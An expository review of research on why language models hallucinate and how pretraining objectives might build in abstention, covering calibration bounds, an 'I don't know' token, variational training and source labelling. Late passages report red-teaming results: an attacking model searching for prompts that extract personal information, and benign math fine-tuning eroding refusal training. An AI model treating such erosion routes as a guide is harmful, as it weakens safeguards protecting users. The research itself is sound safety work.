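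A calibrated base model writes about people whose birthdays it doesn't know roughly as often as the source of its training data does. It makes up the dates, and nearly all are wrong. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, at least about 20% of the model's birthday statements should be false.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the original version of this result, which did not cover prompts or abstention. The *Nature* version covers both. With a probability of at least 99%,

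error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are facts stated only once, not counting abstentions, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. With s at 0.20, 364 wrong dates and no calibration gap, the bound is 0.19 for a billion examples but only 0.08 for a million. The simple rule that 20% seen once means 20% errors therefore holds only for very large corpora.

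The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that nothing in training depends on a birthday missing from the corpus. We can therefore treat the correct date as if it were drawn at random after training, which no learning algorithm can predict. The supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is close to s. It memorises every answer it has seen, abstains on the remaining questions as often as the text does, and otherwise guesses. Facts seen once therefore force an error rate of about s, but no higher.

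Training on more text may not reduce these errors. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their training data, which can turn a repeated fact into one seen once. However, the bound does not imply any errors on facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries.

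### Would a cleaner corpus help?

Developers who want to intervene early in training could keep the same training method but edit the training text, removing errors and adding examples of "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this would not prevent most hallucinations.

Their case is strongest on removing errors, because the theorem's bound holds even for a corpus with no falsehoods. Cleaning the corpus would still prevent some mistakes, since models also copy misconceptions and conspiracy theories from their training text. The theory does not measure how common each type of mistake is in practice, so it does not support the word "most".

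A calibrated model abstains as often as the source it learned from. Suppose that, for people whose birthdays the model never saw, the source gives the date 80% of the time and says "I don't know" 20% of the time. The model will then abstain on 20% of these questions and invent a date for the other 80%. Ordinary text contains few useful abstentions, because people who write down a birthday usually know it.

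Adding abstentions helps to the extent that they replace answers. If the source abstained 60% of the time, the model would invent dates for only 40% of the questions. Since s leaves out abstentions, a developer could reduce the bound to zero by replacing every answer about an obscure person with "I don't know". But the model would then not learn the facts it would otherwise have memorised after seeing them once.

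Changing the training objective could lower the bound. Theorem 1 holds for any model, however it was trained, but its bound is high only if the calibration gap δ is low, and cross-entropy keeps δ low. In their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the theorem against models that never err. One of them always answers "I don't know". It puts all its probability on a single output that is rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls below zero.

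A model can also avoid errors by repeating only sentences from the training text. If the corpus is missing 20% of true statements, the model rejects that 20%, for a misclassification rate of 0.10. It puts all its probability on statements that make up 80% of the source, so its gap is 0.20, and 2 × 0.10 − 0.20 is zero.

A training objective could reward a model for moving probability from unknown dates to "I don't know". This would widen the gap on purpose, and the theorem would then allow an error rate of zero. The theory is therefore a good argument against relying on cleaner text with the usual loss, but it does not rule out building abstention into pretraining with a different loss, such as one that uses a special token for "I don't know".

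### Two meanings of calibration

Kalai and colleagues conclude that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated", where aligned models are those given further training to make them behave well. This doesn't conflict with teaching models to state accurate confidence, because "calibrated" refers to a different comparison in each case. In the theorem, a model is calibrated if its outputs are about as probable as they are in the training text, while stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are true.

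The birthday example shows that a model can have a large calibration gap relative to its training text and still give calibrated stated confidences. If the training text gives a date 80% of the time, a model that always outputs "I don't know" has a calibration gap of 0.8. When a user asks how likely 4 March is to be right, the same model can output "1 in 365", which is perfectly calibrated as a stated confidence. The gap arises because the model accurately expresses uncertainty where the training text usually gives a date.

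A model whose stated confidence is well calibrated may still do better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. They think withholding such answers is often better, because some users ignore low-confidence warnings.

None of this justifies every loss of calibration after pretraining. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, where reinforcement learning made calibration much worse, and present them as what their model suggests. They acknowledge that the exam measures a different type of calibration from the one they study. Its only options were A, B, C and D, so the loss cannot have come from GPT-4 abstaining more. A developer could accept the miscalibration that comes from abstaining and still try to prevent the overconfidence seen on the exam.

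### Objections and tests

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in their preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination is not inevitable, although such results are often read that way. They give the example of a system that has a question-and-answer database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. By their account, errors are inevitable only for base models, and only because of how developers train them. In a talk of the same title, Vempala (2025) added that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

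Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the right thing to blame. They work in Kalai and Vempala's original framework and ask whether a model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. It can, but only if it never produces a statement that is absent from its corpus. They call the probability of producing such a statement the innovation rate, and prove that with a probability of at least 1 − ε,

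hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(ε|U|))

K is the largest possible number of true statements, and |U| is the number of plausible statements outside the corpus. If K/|U| is one in a thousand and ε is 0.05, a model that goes beyond its corpus 10% of the time hallucinates at least 9.8% of the time, whether or not it is calibrated.

This result assumes that, given the corpus, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but false for arithmetic, where a model can work out that 412 + 509 = 921 without having seen it. The result also allows a model to abstain, because "I don't know" is in the corpus and producing it is not innovation. For facts without a pattern, a new objective would therefore have to make the model recall or abstain, since other departures from calibration would not help. Alternatively, Das and Srivastava suggest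 checking a model's outputs and retraining it on the results, which might reduce hallucination even in a model that still goes beyond its corpus.

Language models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which the theory does not easily explain. Publications usually appear many times, in catalogues, on CVs and in other papers, so few of them should be facts seen only once. Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem sets only a minimum rate of hallucination, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is consistent with the theorem, but it means a low share of once-seen facts does not predict a low rate of hallucination.

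The theory also simplifies what counts as an error. A biography with one wrong date and a biography with twenty each count as one error. Kalai and colleagues concede that degrees of error would be more natural for long texts, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on facts about films, and varied how often each fact was repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose from about zero to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too. The bound subtracts miscalibration from the share of facts seen once, which may explain why hallucination rose only half as fast as that share. The exact numbers varied so much between models and datasets that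 Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose. They fine-tuned small transformer models on 10,000 invented biographies, and in one experiment they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last part of training. For T5-Small, this cut hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions held steady, though it would have kept improving under ordinary training. They think the repetition makes the model overconfident about a few facts, so it less often generates facts it barely knows. This makes freely written text more accurate, but it doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance when a user asks about an obscure person.

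The effect of the repetition depended on its timing, in ways that differed between model designs. Two GPT-2 models, which are decoder-only like most current chatbots, hallucinated more after late repetition and 8–10% less after early repetition. "Early" means early in fine-tuning, so the experiment does not test pretraining. Kalai and colleagues cite the study as largely confirming their theory, but it is not fully independent support, because the study lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which matches Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala.

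## Can uncertainty be built into the pretraining objective?

Next-token training gives a model some internal signal of its uncertainty, but doesn't teach the model to express it. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) compared small models of Classical Chinese, English and Japanese. The models were worse at predicting text on unfamiliar subjects, yet none expressed significantly more doubt when asked about those subjects. How often they hedged depended on the conventions of their training text. Writers of Classical Chinese often professed ignorance as a courtesy, and the Chinese model repeated their formula even on familiar topics. The Japanese models, trained on Wikipedia, hardly ever hedged.

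Results from a few small models are weak evidence for the paper's general conclusion that language modelling never produces expressions of doubt, but they do show why some researchers want to change the objective instead of hoping that the training text contains enough honest hedging for models to copy.

### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an [IDK] token to a model's vocabulary and changed the loss so that the model learns when to use it. This method, [IDK]-tuning, needs no labelled questions because ordinary text already contains the correct answer to every prediction, which is the next token.

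Ordinary training sets a target of 1 on the correct token and 0 on everything else. [IDK]-tuning moves part of the target to [IDK] whenever the model's top choice is wrong:

target for the correct token = 1 − λ

target for [IDK] = λ = Π × (1 − p(correct) / p(top))

Here p(correct) is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and p(top) is the highest probability it gave to any token. Cohen and colleagues call λ the uncertainty factor. Π is a cap between 0 and 1, which they set at one half.

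Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and its top choice 0.5. The ratio of the two is 0.4, so λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.3. The new target is 0.7 on the correct token and 0.3 on [IDK]. The model still learns the right continuation, but it also learns that [IDK] would have been reasonable here.

If the model's top choice is correct, λ is zero and the usual loss applies, plus a penalty for needless use of the new token:

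penalty = −log(1 − p([IDK]))

A model that gives [IDK] a probability of 0.1 on a prediction it gets right pays 0.105. At 0.5 it pays 0.69.

The cap keeps a model from minimizing the loss by always predicting [IDK]. With Π at 1, a model that gave [IDK] all its probability everywhere would have a p(correct)/p(top) ratio of zero, so λ would be 1, the whole target would sit on [IDK] and the loss would be zero. Cohen and colleagues report that training with the plain version of the loss does collapse into predicting [IDK] almost all the time. With Π at one half, at least half of every target stays on the correct token, so a model that always predicts [IDK] has a very high loss.

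A model trained this way can learn to prefer [IDK], even though no single target ranks it above the correct token, because the correct token changes from one case to the next. In the example of strangers' birthdays, if each date is one token and the model gives the most popular date 0.6% and a typical date 0.25%, λ is about 0.29 for a typical date. Averaged over many strangers, [IDK] receives about 29% of the target and the other 71% is spread over 365 dates, with less than 1% for each, so [IDK] becomes the most likely token.

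### What it did for Mistral 7B

The main experiment applied this loss to the base model Mistral 7B for about 1 billion tokens of varied text from a public collection called The Pile. That makes it continued pretraining. Cohen and colleagues then tested the model on factual questions, which they had GPT-4 rephrase as sentences to complete. They counted [IDK] as an abstention and measured:

- precision: the share of attempted answers that are right;
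- recall: the share of all questions that the model answers correctly;
- F1: the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that always answers has the same value for all three. The comparison includes three ways to make the original Mistral abstain without retraining it. In the first, the model abstains when the probability of the answer's first token is below a threshold. The second uses P(True). The third is a simplified form of semantic entropy that samples several answers and abstains unless more than half agree.

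| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | TriviaQA F1 | PopQA precision | PopQA recall | PopQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary training on the same text | 52.2 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| Probability threshold | 70.4 | 41.1 | 51.9 | 64.6 | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| P(True) | 58.8 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 40.3 | 29.0 | 33.7 |
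| Semantic entropy | 68.5 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 68.7 | 20.4 | 31.5 |
| [IDK]-tuning | 72.5 | 52.0 | 60.6 | 78.1 | 20.5 | 32.5 |

Out of every 100 TriviaQA questions, the original model gets 52 right and 48 wrong. The [IDK]-tuned model also gets 52 right, but gets only about 20 wrong and abstains on the other 28.

On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things, tuning reduces both errors and correct answers. Per 100 questions, the original model gets 35 or 36 right and the rest wrong. The tuned model gets about 20 right and 6 wrong, and abstains on 74. It makes almost 60 fewer errors but also gives about 15 fewer correct answers, a drop of more than two-fifths. F1 falls as a result, though a user who is badly hurt by wrong answers might still prefer the tuned model.

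Training Mistral on the same billion extra tokens with the usual loss changed almost nothing, as the row for ordinary training shows. The gain therefore comes from the new objective rather than the added training text.

[IDK]-tuning narrowly beats semantic entropy on all five factual tests (these two and three parts of an older set called LAMA), with an F1 lead of 0.3 to 1.7 points. On PopQA its precision is clearly better, 78.1 against 68.7, at the same recall. It is also more practical in that it needs only one answer per question, while semantic entropy needs many. But semantic entropy works on a finished model without retraining.

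On a mixed set of mostly multiple-choice tests, average precision rose from 28.2 to 48.8 and recall fell from 28.2 to 20.8. Cohen and colleagues think the smaller benefit on these tests means the model is more certain when it can see the options.

A manual review of 200 of the tuned Mistral's wrong answers found that 68.5% were the same wrong answers the model had given before tuning, while 9% were on questions it had previously answered correctly. In another 16%, the model abstained in ordinary words, such as "unknown" or "mystery". The loss never rewards those words directly, so the model seems to have generalised a little beyond the new token.

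### Smaller models and a numerical failure

The method worked less well in small models. Cohen and colleagues ran it on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that recall and F1 rose steadily with size. Recall collapsed in the two smallest models, which had 70 and 160 million parameters. At the worst point in training, none of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions was correct.

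Unlike the flood of [IDK] that the cap prevents, this failure came from the token's starting probability. A pretrained model has never seen the new token, and these two models gave it a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The loss contains the term −λ log p([IDK]), which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The huge loss produced huge parameter updates, and the models' predictions drifted towards giving every token the same probability. They had only partly recovered by the end of training. In the 410-million-parameter model, the starting probability was still below 5 in a billion, but that was enough to keep training stable. The researchers suggest that a better starting value for the token might prevent this in the small models, but they leave that to future work.

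### Hard to predict is not the same as unknown

The deeper problem is that the loss can't tell ignorance from variety. Suppose a certain context is followed by word A half the time, by B 30% of the time and by C 20% of the time. All three are perfectly good continuations, and the model knows these frequencies exactly. When A follows, the model counts as right. When B follows, λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.3/0.5), or 0.2. When C follows, it is 0.3. Averaged over many occurrences, the target becomes:

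| | A | B | C | [IDK] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Average target under [IDK]-tuning | 50% | 24% | 14% | 12% |

The model has nothing left to learn here, yet the loss still trains it to say that it doesn't know. The penalty for needless [IDK] reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. The loss also lowers the probability the model assigns to rarer continuations. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, the modified loss is not a proper scoring rule.

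Tests on longer text suggest that this happens in practice. When Cohen and colleagues had the tuned Mistral summarise documents, they told it to ignore [IDK] because the token was so likely to appear somewhere in a long passage. With the token blocked, the summaries were only slightly worse than the original model's. The researchers concede that their objective may be ill-posed for some tokens, and propose applying it only to those likely to convey facts, such as names.

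The uncertainty factor λ also fails to register complete uncertainty. If the model gave all 365 dates the same probability, the correct date would tie for first place, so λ would be zero and nothing would go to [IDK]. If the model gave a wrong date 98% and the right one 1%, λ would be 0.495, almost the maximum. The factor measures how far the correct token's probability falls below that of the most probable token, so it is largest for confident mistakes.

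A better signal exists, at a price. Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025), in *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty by running the model many times on the same text with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called dropout. For each token they compute

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

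If half the runs give word A 90% and word B 10%, and the other half give the reverse, the average prediction is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69. Each run has an entropy of 0.33. The difference, 0.37, reflects disagreement between the runs, which indicates missing knowledge. If every run gives an even split, the difference is zero, and the uncertainty exists because both words are acceptable.

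Liu and colleagues note that a good estimate can take hundreds of runs. A training step normally takes about as much computation as three forward runs of the model, one to make the predictions and the equivalent of two to compute the updates. A hundred extra runs per step would therefore multiply the computation by about 34, and initial pretraining for the larger Olmo 3 would take about four years instead of 44 days.

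They avoid this by using the loss on each token, which correlates with epistemic uncertainty, as a rough proxy for it. But they use this signal to choose which tokens a model should learn from during post-training, and don't teach the model to express it. Their models have 1 to 2 billion parameters. More recently, *Distilling What Matters* (2026) used repeated dropout runs to estimate epistemic uncertainty for each token, in work on training one model from another's predictions.

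### Later work with the token

In their 2025 study of probes, Cohen and colleagues went back to the [IDK]-tuned Mistral to test whether the training had sharpened its internal signal of being right or wrong. They concluded that it had, based on a chart that averages results across datasets at each layer. Their accuracy figures for the best layer on each dataset give this conclusion less support. Probe accuracy was lower for the tuned model than for the original on nine of 16 datasets, and the average fell from 69% to 67%. Accuracy rose from 75% to 83% on PopQA but fell from 76% to 69% on TriviaQA. [IDK]-tuning clearly changed the model's outputs, but there is little sign that it improved the internal signal.

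*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) moves a similar token into fine-tuning and compares placing it before the answer, after the answer, or in place of the answer. Placing it after the answer worked best overall. Its probability then stays near zero until the answer is almost complete, so the model can take into account what it has just written, whereas in [IDK]-tuning it has to decide before the first word.

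This finding is hard to apply to pretraining. A question-and-answer example has a clear end, where a training program can insert the token. In running text, a sentence can contain several claims, and nothing marks where each one ends and the model should output its assessment.

### Why the method has not run from scratch

Cohen and colleagues say they started from finished base models because training a competitive model from scratch would have cost too much, and because the uncertainty factor requires a model whose probabilities are already meaningful.

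Cohen and colleagues trained on a billion tokens, about 1/5,900 of the 5.9 trillion used for Olmo 3. A fair test of training from scratch would also need a second model, trained on the same text with the ordinary loss, for comparison. They note that a typical academic laboratory can't do this with a large enough model.

The model needs a rough initial calibration because of how the formula sets λ. Language models learn early how common each word is. Suppose an early model gives "the" 5% everywhere, while the correct token typically gets 0.1%. Then λ is 0.49 on most predictions, and [IDK] receives almost half of the total target, far more than any real word. The model would soon predict [IDK] everywhere. The penalty couldn't correct this, because it applies only when the model's top choice is right. Training might still recover, since the correct token keeps at least half of each target. A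 developer could also raise the cap slowly from zero, but then the full objective would not be present from the first step.

Experiments on small models are a poor substitute for experiments on large ones. The method works better as models get larger, and a tiny model knows so few facts that abstention is hard to measure, so a failure at 70 million parameters would be weak evidence of failure at 7 billion. The rounding problem, at least, would probably disappear, because [IDK] would have about the same probability as any other token at the start of pretraining.

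Training from scratch could also reveal a drawback that doesn't show up in continued pretraining. In each update, the push on a token's score is its target minus its current probability. In the earlier example, the push on the correct token is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, in ordinary training and 0.7 − 0.2, or 0.5, with [IDK]-tuning. The weaker push did little harm to Mistral because it had already learned most of what it would learn. It could do more harm to a new model, which still has every fact to learn, including those that appear only once. Cohen and colleagues leave the question of how their loss interacts with learning new knowledge to future work.

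### A distribution over the weights

Variational training does begin at the first step. An ordinary network stores one number for each weight (the main kind of parameter). A variational one learns a probability distribution for each weight, so the network also represents how sure it is of what it has learned. The objective is

λ × average loss over weights drawn from q + D(q ‖ p)

Here q is the distribution being learned, p is the prior (a starting assumption about the weights) and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This λ is usually the number of training examples, so more data lets q move further from the prior and become narrower. This λ is unrelated to the uncertainty factor.

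This worked badly in large networks for years. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) introduced IVON, a method that takes about as much compute as Adam, the standard training algorithm. IVON gives each weight a mean and a standard deviation. Each training step runs as follows.

1. Draw one value for every weight from its distribution.
2. Compute the loss and its slope at those values.
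3. Multiply each weight's slope by its distance from the mean and divide by the variance. On average, this gives the curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as that weight changes.
4. Move the mean downhill, with smaller steps where the curvature is high.
5. Set the standard deviation to 1/√(λ(h + δ)), where h is a running average of the curvature and δ is a small constant.

If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, the data constrain that weight tightly, and its standard deviation becomes small. Quadrupling the curvature halves the standard deviation, as long as δ is negligible. A weight that the data hardly constrain keeps a wide distribution. Networks made by sampling several complete sets of weights should agree where the data were informative and disagree elsewhere. Liu and colleagues use dropout to measure the same kind of disagreement.

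Shen and colleagues trained three GPT-2 models from scratch, with 125, 355 and 773 million parameters, on 49.2 billion tokens of web text. They compared IVON with AdamW, a common version of Adam, by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better).

| GPT-2 size | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

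This shows that a language model can be pretrained variationally without losing quality. Loss and perplexity can fall without any gain in calibration, so the result doesn't show that the language models became better calibrated. The calibration figures in the main results come from image classifiers. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled pictures, ECE was 0.066 with AdamW and 0.022 with IVON, and accuracy rose from 75.2% to 77.5%.

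Much of that improvement depends on averaging the predictions of 64 networks drawn from the learned distribution. A single network using only the mean weights had an ECE of 0.035, hardly better than the 0.038 of a network trained with plain gradient descent (SGD). The contrast was sharper on CIFAR-100, where a smaller network, ResNet-18, had an ECE of 0.113 with SGD, 0.152 with IVON's mean weights and 0.021 after averaging. Averaging lowered GPT-2's perplexity only with more than eight networks. A chatbot would therefore have to run many times for every token it writes, and it would still need further training to put its uncertainty into words.

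Later experiments don't settle whether the method suits current large models. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) trained GPT-2 from scratch again, this time with a refined version of IVON, 125 million parameters and 50 billion tokens. Perplexity improved, but training became no faster, and ordinary IVON with three times as many examples per step gave similar results for the same compute. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) measured the overhead on models that answer questions about pictures. Training took 0.8% longer than with AdamW on a small model and 4.2% longer on a larger one, which also needed noticeably more memory. Neither increase in training time would deter a developer, but the overhead grew with model size.

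For larger models, researchers have applied the idea to fine-tuning. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) fine-tunes language models with IVON. For the larger ones, it learns a distribution only over small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters) and keeps the pretrained weights fixed. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) uses a related variational method for adapters on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and on a 30-billion-parameter model that activates only some of its parameters for each token. The paper reports good calibration on data unlike the training set. In both cases, the distribution covers only what the adapters learned. It can't represent uncertainty about a fact the model learned in pretraining, because the weights that store the fact each have a single fixed value.

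### Noise before data

The earliest possible intervention comes before the model sees any real data. In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) train on random noise first, an idea they took from the brain, where spontaneous activity shapes connections before birth. They argue that overconfidence begins with the usual random starting weights, which can make an untrained network strongly prefer one answer for no reason.

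Their remedy is a warm-up before the network trains on real images. At every step, the network receives new images of pure noise with randomly chosen labels, so it can learn only that the labels are unpredictable. With ten equally likely labels, a network that gives one label a probability of 90% and splits the rest equally has an average loss of 4.06, while a network that gives each label 10% has a loss of 2.30. Training therefore lowers the network's confidence to 10%, which is exactly how often it is right.

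Cheon and Paik tested this on simple feedforward networks with two to six layers, each 256 units wide. After the warm-up, they trained the networks on 500 to 32,000 real pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of animals and vehicles in ten categories. Confidence and accuracy rose together during this training, and the remaining gap between them was not statistically distinguishable from zero across ten networks. Calibration improved at every depth and data size they tried, most in deeper networks with little data. The networks were also less confident about pictures of house numbers, which they had never seen.

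The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026. In the press release *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026), the researchers' university, KAIST, says it expects the technique to apply to the initialisation of nearly all deep learning models. In their 2024 preprint, Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they used small networks and simple tasks, and that training one large language model can cost millions of dollars. They are still confident that the result will carry over to language models, because these also output probabilities.

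That shared feature is not enough evidence, because the warm-up corrects two conditions that large language models mostly lack. The first is overconfidence before training. Developers normally use small starting weights, so an untrained language model already spreads its probability almost evenly, and its first loss is close to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10.8 for GPT-2. The second is a shortage of data relative to the size of the network, which Cheon and Paik identify as a cause of miscalibration. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens and produces base models whose answers are fairly well calibrated without any warm-up.

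The damage Nakkiran and colleagues measured came later, in post-training, so a few steps on noise at the start of pretraining could prevent it only if their effect survived everything in between. The lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs is the more promising part of the result, because language models do have a problem with confidence on such inputs. An affordable test could train a small GPT-2 with and without the warm-up and compare its confidence on familiar and unfamiliar text.

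## Can a model learn during pretraining which texts to distrust?

Ordinary pretraining presents every document in the same way and applies the same loss to each. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of texts about Apple's Tim Cook, which range from biographies to the joke "Tim doesn't cook anymore". The model has only the style and content of these texts to distinguish the joke from the biographies.

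Labeling each text by how careful its source is could help a model learn which texts to distrust. Suppose 60% of the documents that mention a fact come from careful sources, which get it right 95% of the time, and the other 40% come from careless sources, which get it right 30% of the time. If the two groups write in similar styles and there are no labels, the model learns to give the correct version a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 69%. With labels, it can learn 95% for careful sources and 30% for careless ones. Its average loss on this fact then falls from 0.62 to 0.36, so next-token training pushes the model to use the labels without any change to the loss function. After training, a developer can put the label for careful sources in front of everything the model writes.

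### How finished models weigh sources

Models trained without such labels still learn something about sources, because the web contains many remarks about which sites to believe. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, examined whether finished models act on that knowledge. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of seven sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica down to unattributed conspiracy tracts. Each document carried a web address or the word "unknown", and they instructed the models being tested to ignore untrustworthy sources.

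The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contains the answer, so the model should abstain. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give different figures, and the model should report the figure from the reliable one. In the third, the model summarises a topic from both kinds of document and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable one. The table gives the percentage of failures when the unreliable document was a conspiracy tract and the reliable one, if any, was in the style of Britannica.

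| Failures (%) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tract has the answer | 96.2 | 99.3 | 46.7 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| The tract contradicts Britannica | 32.5 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Summary of both documents | 40.2 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 26.8 | 42.2 |

OpenAI's o3 almost always picked Britannica's figure over the tract's, but it repeated the tract's figure every time there was no alternative. It could evidently tell the two sources apart but failed to abstain. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that every model they tested could say which sources were better when asked. They also tried 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, with an invented detail inserted into both. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 24% of a sample of these, often by answering "I don't know" and then explaining that Reuters was more trustworthy.

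These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The test also covers only documents that a model reads while answering, not the ones it learned from. The problem is harder for those, because a fact the model recalls has no source address attached. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest pretraining with labels as one possible remedy.

### Marking sentences as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment with quality labels in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence, or each line of code, and the researchers put a special token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. They trained the models with the usual loss and started generation with the "good" token, a method they call conditional training.

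The researchers tested conditional training on three problems: offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the official style guide. The model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. The conditionally trained model was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage and nearly as good on a set of language-understanding tasks, but it was worse at writing working code. Deleting documents that scored badly also reduced bad text, but on two of the three problems it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried. If an offensive text stays in the corpus and is marked as offensive, a model can learn grammar and facts from it without imitating the offence.

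The study also compared marking text throughout pretraining with marking it only towards the end. For the late versions, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of training and finished the training with marks. On personal information, the scores (items detected per character of generated text) were:

| When the text carried marks | Marked tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
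| Throughout pretraining | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last half | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth | about 0.33 billion | 0.0023 |

Marking text throughout pretraining also made the model more robust. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that would draw out personal information. After ten rounds, the model trained with marks throughout did as badly as a late-marked model did after one. Its failures were still rising at that point, so it was still vulnerable.

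The apparent advantage of an early start in the table may come from the amount of marked text, since the model that started earliest also saw the most. Korbak and colleagues attribute the result to the quantity of feedback. To isolate timing, a researcher would have to give two models the same number of marked tokens, one early and one late. Some evidence suggests that not all the text needs marking. Korbak and colleagues cite Google's work on PaLM 2, which got good results on toxicity by marking only a fraction of the pretraining text.

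None of the three problems concerns truth. Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the things a model should not imitate, but they did not build a scorer for them. An email address in a leaked document may be accurate, so a model can learn to avoid repeating it without learning what to disbelieve.

### Does an early mark last?

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested how well what a model learns in pretraining persists through later training, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted copies of a warning token at random positions in texts their scorers judged unsafe, amounting to 5% of each text's length. The model learned to predict the token in unsafe text, so the probability it gives the token is a running estimate of how unsafe the text is. While the model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations, discards the half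 with the highest probability of a warning, and keeps the most likely of the rest.

Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned their models to refuse harmful requests, after which all of them refused nearly every time. Next they fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics, which is known to weaken this kind of training. A model with ordinary pretraining then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for one that had the warning token only in fine-tuning and about 8% for one that had it in pretraining.

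The gap between 8% and 30% probably overstates the value of early marking, because the 8% model's pretraining seems to have differed in other ways too. The full recipe also included harmful texts rewritten with explanations, dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and essays on why certain acts are wrong. These additions alone lowered compliance from 38.8% to 20.0%. If the 8% model was trained on them, then adding the token in pretraining cut compliance by more than half, from 20% to 8%, while adding it in fine-tuning cut compliance by less than a quarter, from 38.8% to 30%. The token still worked better in pretraining, but by a smaller margin. This is the most direct evidence that an early mark lasts, though it concerns marking texts as dangerous rather than unreliable.

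Simply removing the unsafe text made things worse. A model pretrained on only the safest documents complied with 43.8% of harmful requests after later training on mathematics. Maini and colleagues think it never learned to recognise what it should refuse. If the same holds for reliability, a developer who wants a model to recognise bad sources should leave some of them in the corpus.

### Tags that name the source

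Most web text already comes with a web address, whereas a scorer has to judge every sentence. MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown), a method from Gao and colleagues, puts the site's address before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. The loss covers only the document, so the model does not have to predict the address. The last 10% of training uses plain documents so that the model also works without addresses. Without this final stage, the model averaged only 50.3% on ten standard tests when given no addresses, compared with 55.7% for ordinary pretraining.

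With the cooldown, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7%, a score an ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach. The method helped at all four sizes tried, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each. A better sense of reliability would naturally show on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The 1.6-billion-parameter model's score there rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but the ordinary model with extra data reached 37.8%, so the addresses may have helped only by making training more efficient.

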